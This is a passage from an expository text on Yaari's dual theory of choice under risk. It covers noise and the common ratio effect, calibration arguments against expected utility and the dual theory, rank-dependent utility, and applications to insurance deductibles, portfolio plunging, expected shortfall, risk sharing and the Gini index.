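People often answer the same question differently when asked again, and this randomness can imitate the common ratio effect. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser chooses the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in expected utility. If d is 1 in the original problem, they choose the better option 73% of the time. Dividing the winning probabilities by four reduces d to 0.25, so they choose it only 56% of the time. If the better option is the safe one, the person seems more willing to take risks in the second problem, although their preferences fit expected utility in both.

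For this reason, McGranaghan and colleagues proposed in 2024 to ask people for valuations instead of choices. They found no systematic common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are also biased under reasonable assumptions about noise. They prefer to use choices and test whether the majority changes sides, which the kind of noise in the example cannot cause. By this test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each occur in 10% of cases. The difference suggests that experimenters had often chosen probabilities and prizes that produce the effect, so it looks real but limited to certain probabilities and prizes.

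Random errors can also produce an apparent dual paradox. Doubling all payoffs doubles the difference between two dual values, so a person who follows the dual theory with random errors makes fewer mistakes at the higher stakes. In the group whose choices were all settled by one draw, 63% took the riskier option in pair 1. If everyone in the group had the same preferences and made errors according to the formula above, doubling the payoffs would raise this to about 75%. The observed figure was 76%, so the dual theory with errors roughly predicts the apparent violation.

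Adding $12 to every payoff leaves the difference between the two dual values unchanged, so these errors can't explain the other violation. Errors that grow with the size of the payoffs could explain it, because they would push the share of safe choices from 15.5% towards one half.

### Rabin's argument and its mirror image

The experiments so far test for inconsistent choices. Another kind of criticism starts from consistent choices and shows that, under a given theory, they imply something absurd elsewhere. The economist Matthew Rabin argued this way against expected utility in 2000. *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2012) presents his argument alongside a similar one against the dual theory.

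In their version of Rabin's argument, John turns down an even chance to lose $100 or gain $110 at every wealth level from $125 to about $24,000. Under expected utility, refusing the bet means that gaining $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. If utility is concave, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is then worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. The same holds for each successive $210 range, so after 115 ranges an extra dollar is worth less than 0.00002 of what it was worth at the start. John would therefore prefer $3,000 for sure to an even chance of $125 or $3.2 million.

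The dual theory can account for John's choices. His refusals require only that f(0.5) be at most 100/210, or about 0.476, and someone with that value of f(0.5) would value the bet on $3.2 million at about $1.5 million.

Jane's choices reverse the situation. She compares a chance p of $30 with a lottery that gives a chance p − 0.05 of $30 and a 0.10 chance of $10. She prefers the second lottery at every p from 0.05 to 0.95, in steps of 0.05. Expected utility requires this consistency, since if she prefers it at one p she must prefer it at all of them. Under the dual theory she prefers it when

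10 × [f(p + 0.05) − f(p − 0.05)] ≥ 30 × [f(p) − f(p − 0.05)],

which rearranges to

f(p + 0.05) − f(p) ≥ 2 × [f(p) − f(p − 0.05)].

Each of the twenty steps in f has to be at least twice as large as the one before. The ten steps above p = 0.5 add up to at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the ten below it, so f(0.5) is at most 1/1,025. Jane would therefore take $3,000 for sure over an even chance of $3 million.

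Both arguments apply a mild preference many times, and the effects multiply into an absurd choice. John refuses bets over small sums, but the absurdity appears only with large ones, so a defender of expected utility can doubt that anyone would refuse the bet at every wealth level. Jane's absurd choice appears at any scale, because under the dual theory, multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves preferences unchanged. If she prefers $3,000 to an even chance of $3 million, she also prefers $3 to an even chance of $3,000.

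Cox and colleagues also tested whether people behave like John and Jane. To test for John's pattern, they had subjects in Calcutta and Magdeburg choose between a sure amount and a 50-50 bet that paid either more or less than it, at six different amounts. In Calcutta, an estimated 82% of 40 people consistently declined to risk 50 rupees to gain 90, and 43% of a group of 30 declined to risk 20 rupees to gain 30. In Magdeburg, 54% of 41 people declined to risk 100 euros to gain 110.

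For Jane's pattern, subjects faced nine pairs with p from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Experiment | Prizes | People | Estimated share with Jane's pattern | The dual theory then implies that 1,000 for sure beats an even chance of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | $14 and $4 | 39 and 34 | 74% and 81% | 98,000 |
| Atlanta | $40 and $10 | 22 and 35 | 56% and 76% | 244,000 |
| Magdeburg | €40 and €10 | 31 | 65% | 244,000 |
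| Calcutta | 400 and 80 rupees | 40 | 72% | 1 million |

For Atlanta, the first figure in each cell comes from people paid for one randomly chosen decision. The second comes from people paid a ninth of their total winnings, with a single draw used for all their choices, a payment method that is valid under the dual theory. Jane's pattern was more common with the valid method, so a defender of the theory can't attribute the pattern to how people were paid.

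A better reply is that the estimates come from a model in which each person truly prefers the same kind of lottery in all nine pairs and departs from it only by mistake. The model therefore treats someone whose preference really does switch once as p rises as a person who makes mistakes. Dora, for instance, would take the three-outcome lottery at p = 0.1 and the two-outcome one in the other eight pairs when the prizes are $14 and $4. Because the model misclassifies people like her, the reported shares may be too high.

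The absurd consequence does not depend on all nine answers. Without the two pairs closest to certainty, the choices in the first Atlanta experiment still imply that people would prefer 1,000 for sure to an even chance of 15,700. An inverted-S function doesn't avoid this result either, because the steps still have to double along its convex part. The critique is therefore serious for anyone who wants to apply the dual theory to individuals at ordinary odds, and more serious than the scattered violations of the dual paradoxes.

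### Rank-dependent utility

The obvious repair is Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, which puts utilities in place of the payoffs in the dual formula. The value of a prospect is

U(X) = u(x₁) + Σ (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)) × f(P(X ≥ xᵢ)),

which becomes expected utility if f(p) = p.

If a person has a curved utility function as well as probability weights, they can make the Allais choices without also being extremely cautious about small sums. Suppose the weights are Tversky and Kahneman's inverted-S weights, with f(0.99) = 0.912 and f(0.10) = 0.186, and the utility function is u(x) = 1 − e^(−1.5x), with x in millions. The next 4 million add only 0.29 times as much utility as the first million. In units of u(1), A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.912 + 0.186 × 0.29 = 0.97, while C is worth 0.20 and D is worth 0.24, so the person chooses A and D. For a prize of 100 dollars, this utility function is practically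 straight, and the person values an even chance of the prize at about 42 dollars. A person who follows the dual theory with f(p) = p/(7 − 6p) values the same chance at 12.50 dollars.

Rank-dependent utility also allows choices to change when payoffs are doubled or raised by a fixed sum, but only with some utility functions. With the exponential function above, adding $12 to every payoff still never changes a choice. The theory can account for people becoming more cautious after the addition, as they did in the one-choice experiment, only if the utility function's curvature increases with wealth. Economists usually assume that it decreases.

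This change makes the theory less simple. The value of a prospect is no longer an amount of money, and the values of comonotonic prospects no longer add up. One question about a bet on a single prize is no longer enough to find f(p). The theory also becomes open to both calibration arguments. Jane's still applies whenever the utility of the larger prize is more than twice that of the smaller. John's applies when f(0.5) times the possible gain exceeds (1 − f(0.5)) times the possible loss. With f(0.5) = 0.42, refusing to risk 100 for 110 creates no difficulty, because the weights alone explain it. But refusing to risk 50 for 90, as most of the subjects in Calcutta did, leads to the same absurdities as under expected utility.

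If people judge payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point that moves with the offer, John's argument fails but Jane's still holds, because her pairs vary only the probabilities. Cox and colleagues find that neither argument defeats a 1952 model by Harry Markowitz, because it has a movable reference point and leaves probabilities unweighted. However, a model with unweighted probabilities has no simple way to explain the Allais choices.

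Adding a utility function doesn't explain the reverse Allais pair either. It only replaces y/x with u(y)/u(x) in the condition for choosing B with C, and f must still rise less between 0.75 and 1 than between 0.25 and 0.5. It also doesn't explain choices that depend on whether one draw or two settle the options, because rank-dependent utility, too, depends only on each option's probability distribution.

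Bruhin and colleagues sorted their subjects by the theory that best described each one's choices. For 38% this was cumulative prospect theory, which coincides with rank-dependent utility when there are no losses. For 34% it was salience theory, in which people give extra weight to the events where the two options' payoffs differ most strikingly, and for the remaining 28% it was expected utility.

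## How to use the theory for insurance, investment and risk measurement

The dual theory predicts individual choices poorly, but insurers, banks and economists still use its formula because a dual value is an amount of money and the value of a sum of comonotonic risks equals the sum of their values. These properties let them split a decision about a whole distribution into small decisions about its parts, but they also lead to some strange advice.

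### Insuring a loss layer by layer

Suppose someone with wealth w faces a random loss L. Their dual value is

V(w − L) = w − H(L), where H(L) = ∫ g(P(L > t)) dt and g(p) = 1 − f(1 − p).

H(L) is the most a person would pay to be rid of the loss L. The function g weights the chance of losing an amount, just as f weights the chance of gaining one. For Dora, whose f is p², g(p) = 2p − p², so a 0.1 chance of a loss counts as 0.19.

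Suppose Dora rents out vans, and her yearly repair bill is 0, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 with probabilities 0.25, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05. An insurer charges 1.3 times the expected payout, a loading of 30%. We can divide the bill into layers and compare the price of one unit of cover in each layer with what it is worth to Dora.

| Layer of the bill | Chance that the bill reaches it | Price per unit | Worth to Dora |
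|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.9375 |
| Next 4,000 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Last 15,000 | 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.0975 |

Dora should pay the first 1,000 herself and insure the rest. The layers of the loss are comonotonic, so their values add up and she can decide about each one separately.

She buys cover for any layer that the loss reaches with probability p if 2p − p² > 1.3p, which means p < 0.7. She therefore chooses a deductible, an amount she bears before the insurer starts to pay. If her loss were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000, the deductible would be 3,000, because the loss exceeds 3,000 with probability 0.7. This policy costs her 6,095, including the premium and the weighted cost of the loss she keeps, against 6,500 for full cover and 6,667 for none. With a loading of r, the cutoff is 1 − r, so at a loading of 100% she buys nothing.

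Many insurable losses, such as a house fire, have a probability far below 0.7, so Dora insures them in full. By contrast, Mossin showed in 1968 that an expected-utility maximiser buys full cover at a fair price but only partial cover at a loaded one, a result restated in *Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework* (Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin, 2022). A fully insured person has the same wealth whether or not the loss happens. Giving up the last bit of cover therefore exposes them to only a tiny risk, which barely bothers someone with a smooth utility function, and saves them the loading on that bit.

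Suppose Dora and Eugene each have 10,000 and face a 0.1 chance of losing 8,000. Full cover costs 1,040 and is worth 1,520 to Dora, so she buys it. Eugene, whose utility is √x, does best by covering about 47% of the loss.

### When partial cover comes back

Some policies pay a fixed share of every loss. If Dora insures a share s, her total cost is s times the full premium plus (1 − s) times H(L). This is linear in s, so she takes full cover or none. Doherty and Eeckhoudt (1995), in *Optimal Insurance without Expected Utility*, point out that this differs from expected utility. Jaspersen and colleagues find two price thresholds for a person with both a utility function and a weighting function. The person insures fully below the lower threshold and not at all above the higher one. If utility is linear, both thresholds equal g(p)/p, so there is no price at which partial cover is best.

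According to Doherty and Eeckhoudt, people again choose partial cover when the contract has a deductible or when they also face a risk they can't insure. Suppose Dora has an even chance of losing 100, which she can insure at 0.65 per unit of cover, and an unrelated, uninsurable even chance of losing 60. While the uninsured part of the first loss is more than 60, each further unit of cover is worth 0.75 to her. Once it is less than 60, having only the first loss is better than having only the second, and a further unit is worth just 0.625. So she covers 40 of the 100. Without the second risk, she would have insured everything.

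An inverted-S weighting function can lead to a different kind of policy. *Optimal Insurance with Rank-Dependent Utility and Increasing Indemnities* (Xu, Zhou and Zhuang, 2018) derives the best policy at a given premium when utility is linear in money. If the premium is small, the best policy has a deductible. If it is larger, the policy repays small losses in full, pays a constant amount for medium losses and, for large losses, adds cover for the excess above a threshold. The paper requires that neither the payout nor the part the customer bears falls as the loss grows. Without this condition, the best contract could pay less for a bigger loss, and customers would gain by hiding part of the damage.

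The three-part policy depends on the premium being fixed in advance. With an inverted-S function, g(p)/p is below 1 for the layers that a loss is very likely to reach. Someone free to choose how much to spend wouldn't insure those layers at any positive loading, and would buy a deductible policy instead.

In the dual theory, the value of a gamble scales with its payoffs, so Dora would pay up to 1.9 times the expected loss to insure against a 0.1 chance of losing either a phone or a house. This helps explain why people buy warranties, which is hard to explain with expected utility. But because the theory treats value as linear in money, the larger loss gives a household no additional reason to insure the house.

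The evidence on insurance is also mixed. Jaspersen and colleagues conclude that probability weighting explains why people overinsure modest risks, but not why they buy less cover against rare, severe losses than against common, mild ones. Dora, by contrast, accepts a higher markup the rarer the loss is. Probability weighting also doesn't explain why people react so strongly to insurers that might fail to pay. Dora values a policy against a 0.1 chance of loss only about 1% less if the insurer defaults on one claim in a hundred.

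### Investing all or nothing

Suppose an investor divides wealth w between a safe asset with return r and a share whose return exceeds r by a random amount Z. If they put a fraction s in the share, they end up with w(1 + r) + swZ, which has the dual value

w(1 + r) + sw·V(Z).

This is linear in s, so they put everything in the share if V(Z) is positive and nothing if it is negative.

For example, if the safe asset pays 2% and the share loses 10% or gains 30% with equal chances, Dora values the share's return at −10 + 40 × 0.25 = 0%. She buys none, although its mean return is 10%. She would still buy none if the gain were 37%, but at 39% she would put in all her money, and if she could borrow at 2%, she would borrow as much as she could to buy more. An expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function would already hold some of the share at a 30% gain, and would usually adjust the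 amount gradually as the gain rose.

Yaari noticed this behaviour, which economists call plunging. Chambers and Quiggin (2006), in *Dual Approaches to the Analysis of Risk Aversion*, prove that it occurs for everyone who likes mixtures of prospects and whose ranking never changes when all payoffs rise by the same amount or in the same proportion. Changing the weighting function therefore doesn't prevent plunging. A model has to give up one of these properties to predict that investors gradually adjust how much they hold of a single risky asset.

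With several risky assets, Dora does diversify. Suppose two shares each lose 10% or gain 30% with equal chances. She values either share alone as much as a certain return of 0%. A portfolio with half in each is worth more to her, unless the two shares are comonotonic.

| How the shares move | Return on half of each | Dora's value |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | −10% or 30%, equally likely | 0% |
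| Independently | −10%, 10% or 30% with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Always in opposite directions | 10% for certain | 10% |

He, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes*, separate pairs of risks in a similar way to study which kinds of diversification go with weak and with strong risk aversion. Hadar and Seo (1995), in *Asset diversification in Yaari's dual theory*, find that with two or more risky assets, the conditions that are enough to make expected-utility maximisers diversify are also enough for dual-theory investors.

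If the two shares are independent, Dora puts all her money into them, half in each, because the mixture's 2.5% beats the safe 2%. She would not hold either share alone. She still plunges, but now she is choosing between the safe asset and the best mixture of shares.

The split can also be too rigid. If one share paid 3 percentage points more than before in every state, Dora would still hold exactly half of each, and would do so until the advantage reached 5 points. At an equal split, the outcomes in which just one share does well are tied in rank. Any other split makes one of them worse, and that loss outweighs the extra return for her. The split is this rigid because each share has only two possible returns. With a continuous range of returns, the ranks change gradually and so do her holdings.

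### Measuring the risk of losses

Banks and insurers often need one number for how bad a portfolio's losses could be, for example to decide how much capital to hold. A distortion risk measure gives a nonnegative loss L the value

ρ(L) = ∫ h(P(L > t)) dt,

where h never decreases, h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. This is H(L) again, with h in place of g. Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, trace these measures to Yaari's theory and to work by Wang in 1996 on insurance premiums.

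Two common risk measures have this form. Value-at-risk at level 0.95 is the smallest loss that a portfolio has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Its h jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 0.05, so it puts all the weight on one outcome in the ranking from worst to best. Expected shortfall at level 0.95 is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. Its h is p/0.05 up to p = 0.05 and 1 from there on, so it weights each of those outcomes at 20 times its probability and gives the rest no weight.

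The difference matters when a bank spreads its money. Suppose two unrelated bonds each have a 4% chance of losing 100.

| | One bond | Both bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk at level 0.95 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall at level 0.95 | 80 | 103.2 |

Value-at-risk is zero for a single bond because the chance of default is below 5%. With two bonds, the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, so value-at-risk rises to 100, more than the sum of the separate figures. Expected shortfall for the two bonds is 103.2, less than 80 + 80, so splitting the same lending between two borrowers lowers the measured risk. This is because the h of expected shortfall is concave, which corresponds to a convex f and so to risk aversion, while the h of value-at-risk is not concave.

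Expected shortfall is the standard measure of market risk, the risk of losses from price changes, in the Basel Committee's 2019 banking rules, as Van Oosten and Wang (2026) note in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*. The rules use a level of 0.975, so it is the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

A regulator has good reason to want the measure to add up over comonotonic risks. If a bank holds a share and an option to buy more of it, the two never offset each other, so the capital for both should equal the sum of the capital for each. If the capital for both were lower than that sum, a bank could save capital by merging two books that don't hedge each other. If it were higher, the bank could save capital by splitting one position between two desks.

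Additivity also means that capital doubles when a position doubles. This may be too little for a very large position, because the bank might have to sell at a lower price. Expected shortfall also does not depend on outcomes outside the tail. A trader could give away every gain in the best 97.5% of cases without changing the measure, as long as those cases stayed better than the tail. This violates strict dominance, which the representation theorem needs for a strictly increasing f.

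Banks also don't know the true probabilities. Suppose a bank considers two models equally likely, one in which a loss of 100 is impossible and one in which its chance is 5%. At level 0.975, expected shortfall is 0 under the first model and 100 under the second, so the average is 50. But if the bank averages the probabilities, a loss of 100 has a 2.5% chance, and expected shortfall is 100. Van Oosten and Wang show that averaging the shortfalls makes a bank look safer the more its models disagree. They propose computing the shortfall under a set of blended models and taking the largest result, with a larger set for a bank that dislikes this uncertainty more.

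### Sharing a loss and ordering stock

Layers also show how several parties should divide a loss. Suppose a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers and large risks) values losses at the average of the worst 62.5% of outcomes. The weighted cost per unit for each layer of Dora's repair bill is then as follows.

| Layer | Cost to Dora | Cost to the reinsurer |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.9375 | 1 |
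| Next 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Last 15,000 | 0.0975 | 0.08 |

If each layer goes to whoever bears it at the lower weighted cost, Dora keeps the first 1,000 and the reinsurer takes the other 19,000. The total weighted cost is then 4,057.50, compared with 4,440 if Dora bears everything.

Real contracts limit how much each party can hold. If the reinsurer can take on only 15,000, it should first cover the middle layer, where it saves the most (0.03 per unit), and then take 11,000 of the last layer, where it saves 0.0175 per unit. One more unit of capacity would therefore be worth 0.0175. Bernard and colleagues show that with any number of parties, and with limits on what each may hold, the best division is the solution of a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. The solution also gives a price for each layer and the value of loosening each limit. They apply the method to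 a stylised catastrophe programme with a public backstop, and find that the value of extra public capacity drops sharply at the points where different limits start to bind. The method depends on utility being linear in money, because a curved utility function would make the cost of one layer depend on who held the others.

The same method applies to a shop that must order stock before it knows demand. The hundredth unit brings in money only if demand is at least a hundred. A dual-theory seller values each unit at its price times f of the chance of selling it, and orders until that value falls to the unit's cost. If the cost is a quarter of the price, Dora stops at the unit with a 0.5 chance of selling, while a risk-neutral seller continues to the unit with a 0.25 chance. When the seller knows the probabilities of demand, a more cautious seller always orders less.

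Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025), in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, study a seller who knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand, and judges each order by its lowest dual value under any demand distribution that fits them. They conclude that more cautious sellers may order more if overstocking is cheap, but always order less if it is costly. Take a mean of 1,000, a standard deviation of 200, and a seller who puts a weight of 0.9 on the mean profit and 0.1 on the average over the worst outcomes. Their formulas give these orders:

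| Cost as a share of price | Worst 10% of outcomes | Worst 5% of outcomes (more cautious) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,109 | 1,095 |
| 60% | 984 | 986 |
| 86% | 674 | 579 |

The more cautious seller orders more only in the middle row, and only by two units. In this example, the effect is tiny and disappears when stock is very cheap.

### A firm with no dislike of risk

Guriev's firm, which came up with the Allais choices, doesn't care about risk but values projects with two levels of weight. To see why, let C be the amount it spends before it learns the payoff X. It borrows if X falls short of C and saves if X exceeds it. The firm discounts next year's money at a rate between the interest on savings and the interest on loans. In today's money, each unit it borrows costs R_B, which is more than 1, and each unit it saves is worth R_G, which is less than 1. The project's value is the highest possible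 value of

C + R_G × (average surplus) − R_B × (average shortfall).

Suppose the firm raises C by one unit. It gains 1 now, loses R_B later if X is below C, and loses R_G later if X is above C. At the best C, these balance. If p* is the chance that X is below C, then

p*·R_B + (1 − p*)·R_G = 1, so p* = (1 − R_G)/(R_B − R_G).

The firm should therefore spend the payoff at position p* in the line of tickets. When we substitute this into the value, the terms with C cancel, leaving the sum of the payoffs with a weight of R_B on the tickets below p* and R_G on those above it. This is a dual value with two levels of quantile weight.

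For example, if the firm discounts at 10%, earns 4.5% on savings and pays 15.5% on loans, then R_G is 0.95, R_B is 1.05 and p* is 0.5. For the prospect that pays 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it should spend 50. The prospect is worth 50 + 0.95 × 15 − 1.05 × 10 = 53.75 to the firm, a little less than its mean of 55.

The result depends on when the firm decides. If it sees X before spending, it spends exactly X, so it never borrows or saves, and it values the project at its mean. If C is fixed before the firm knows even the odds, the firm behaves like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function has a kink at C. Only a firm that knows the odds but not the outcome when it chooses C follows the dual theory. A tax on profits with no refund for losses can have the same effect as the gap in interest rates.

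Guriev also proves that this model yields no other dual values. If interest rates vary in any other way with the amount borrowed or saved, multiplying all payoffs by the same number can change how the firm ranks projects. So interest rates can explain a firm with two levels of weight, but not Dora's smoothly falling weights. Expected shortfall is the extreme two-level case, in which surplus cash is worth nothing to the firm (R_G = 0).

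### Dora's value and the Gini index

The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same income, to almost 1, if one person in a large population has everything. It equals the average gap between the incomes of two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the mean. Dora values a prospect at the average of the lower of two draws, which is the mean minus half the average gap between them. With f(p) = p², therefore,

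V = mean × (1 − Gini index).

The prospect in Guriev's example has an average gap of 37 between two draws, so its Gini index is 37/110, or about 0.336. Then 55 × (1 − 0.336) gives the 36.5 we computed before.

Dora could use this formula to rank countries if she had to live in one as a randomly chosen resident. A country with a mean income of 40,000 and a Gini index of 0.25 is worth 30,000 to her. One with a mean of 45,000 and an index of 0.40 is worth 27,000, so she prefers the country with the lower mean income.

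Treating money linearly has a drawback here too. Moving 100 from a person at the 80th percentile to one at the 20th raises Dora's value by the same amount whether their incomes are 60,000 and 20,000 or 21,000 and 20,000, provided no one's rank changes. Eugene would value the transfer much more in the first case, because the income gap is larger. Dora's weights depend only on how many people stand between the two. A transfer to someone a few places below therefore counts for almost nothing, whether it goes from a billionaire to a millionaire or between two people who both earn about 30,000.
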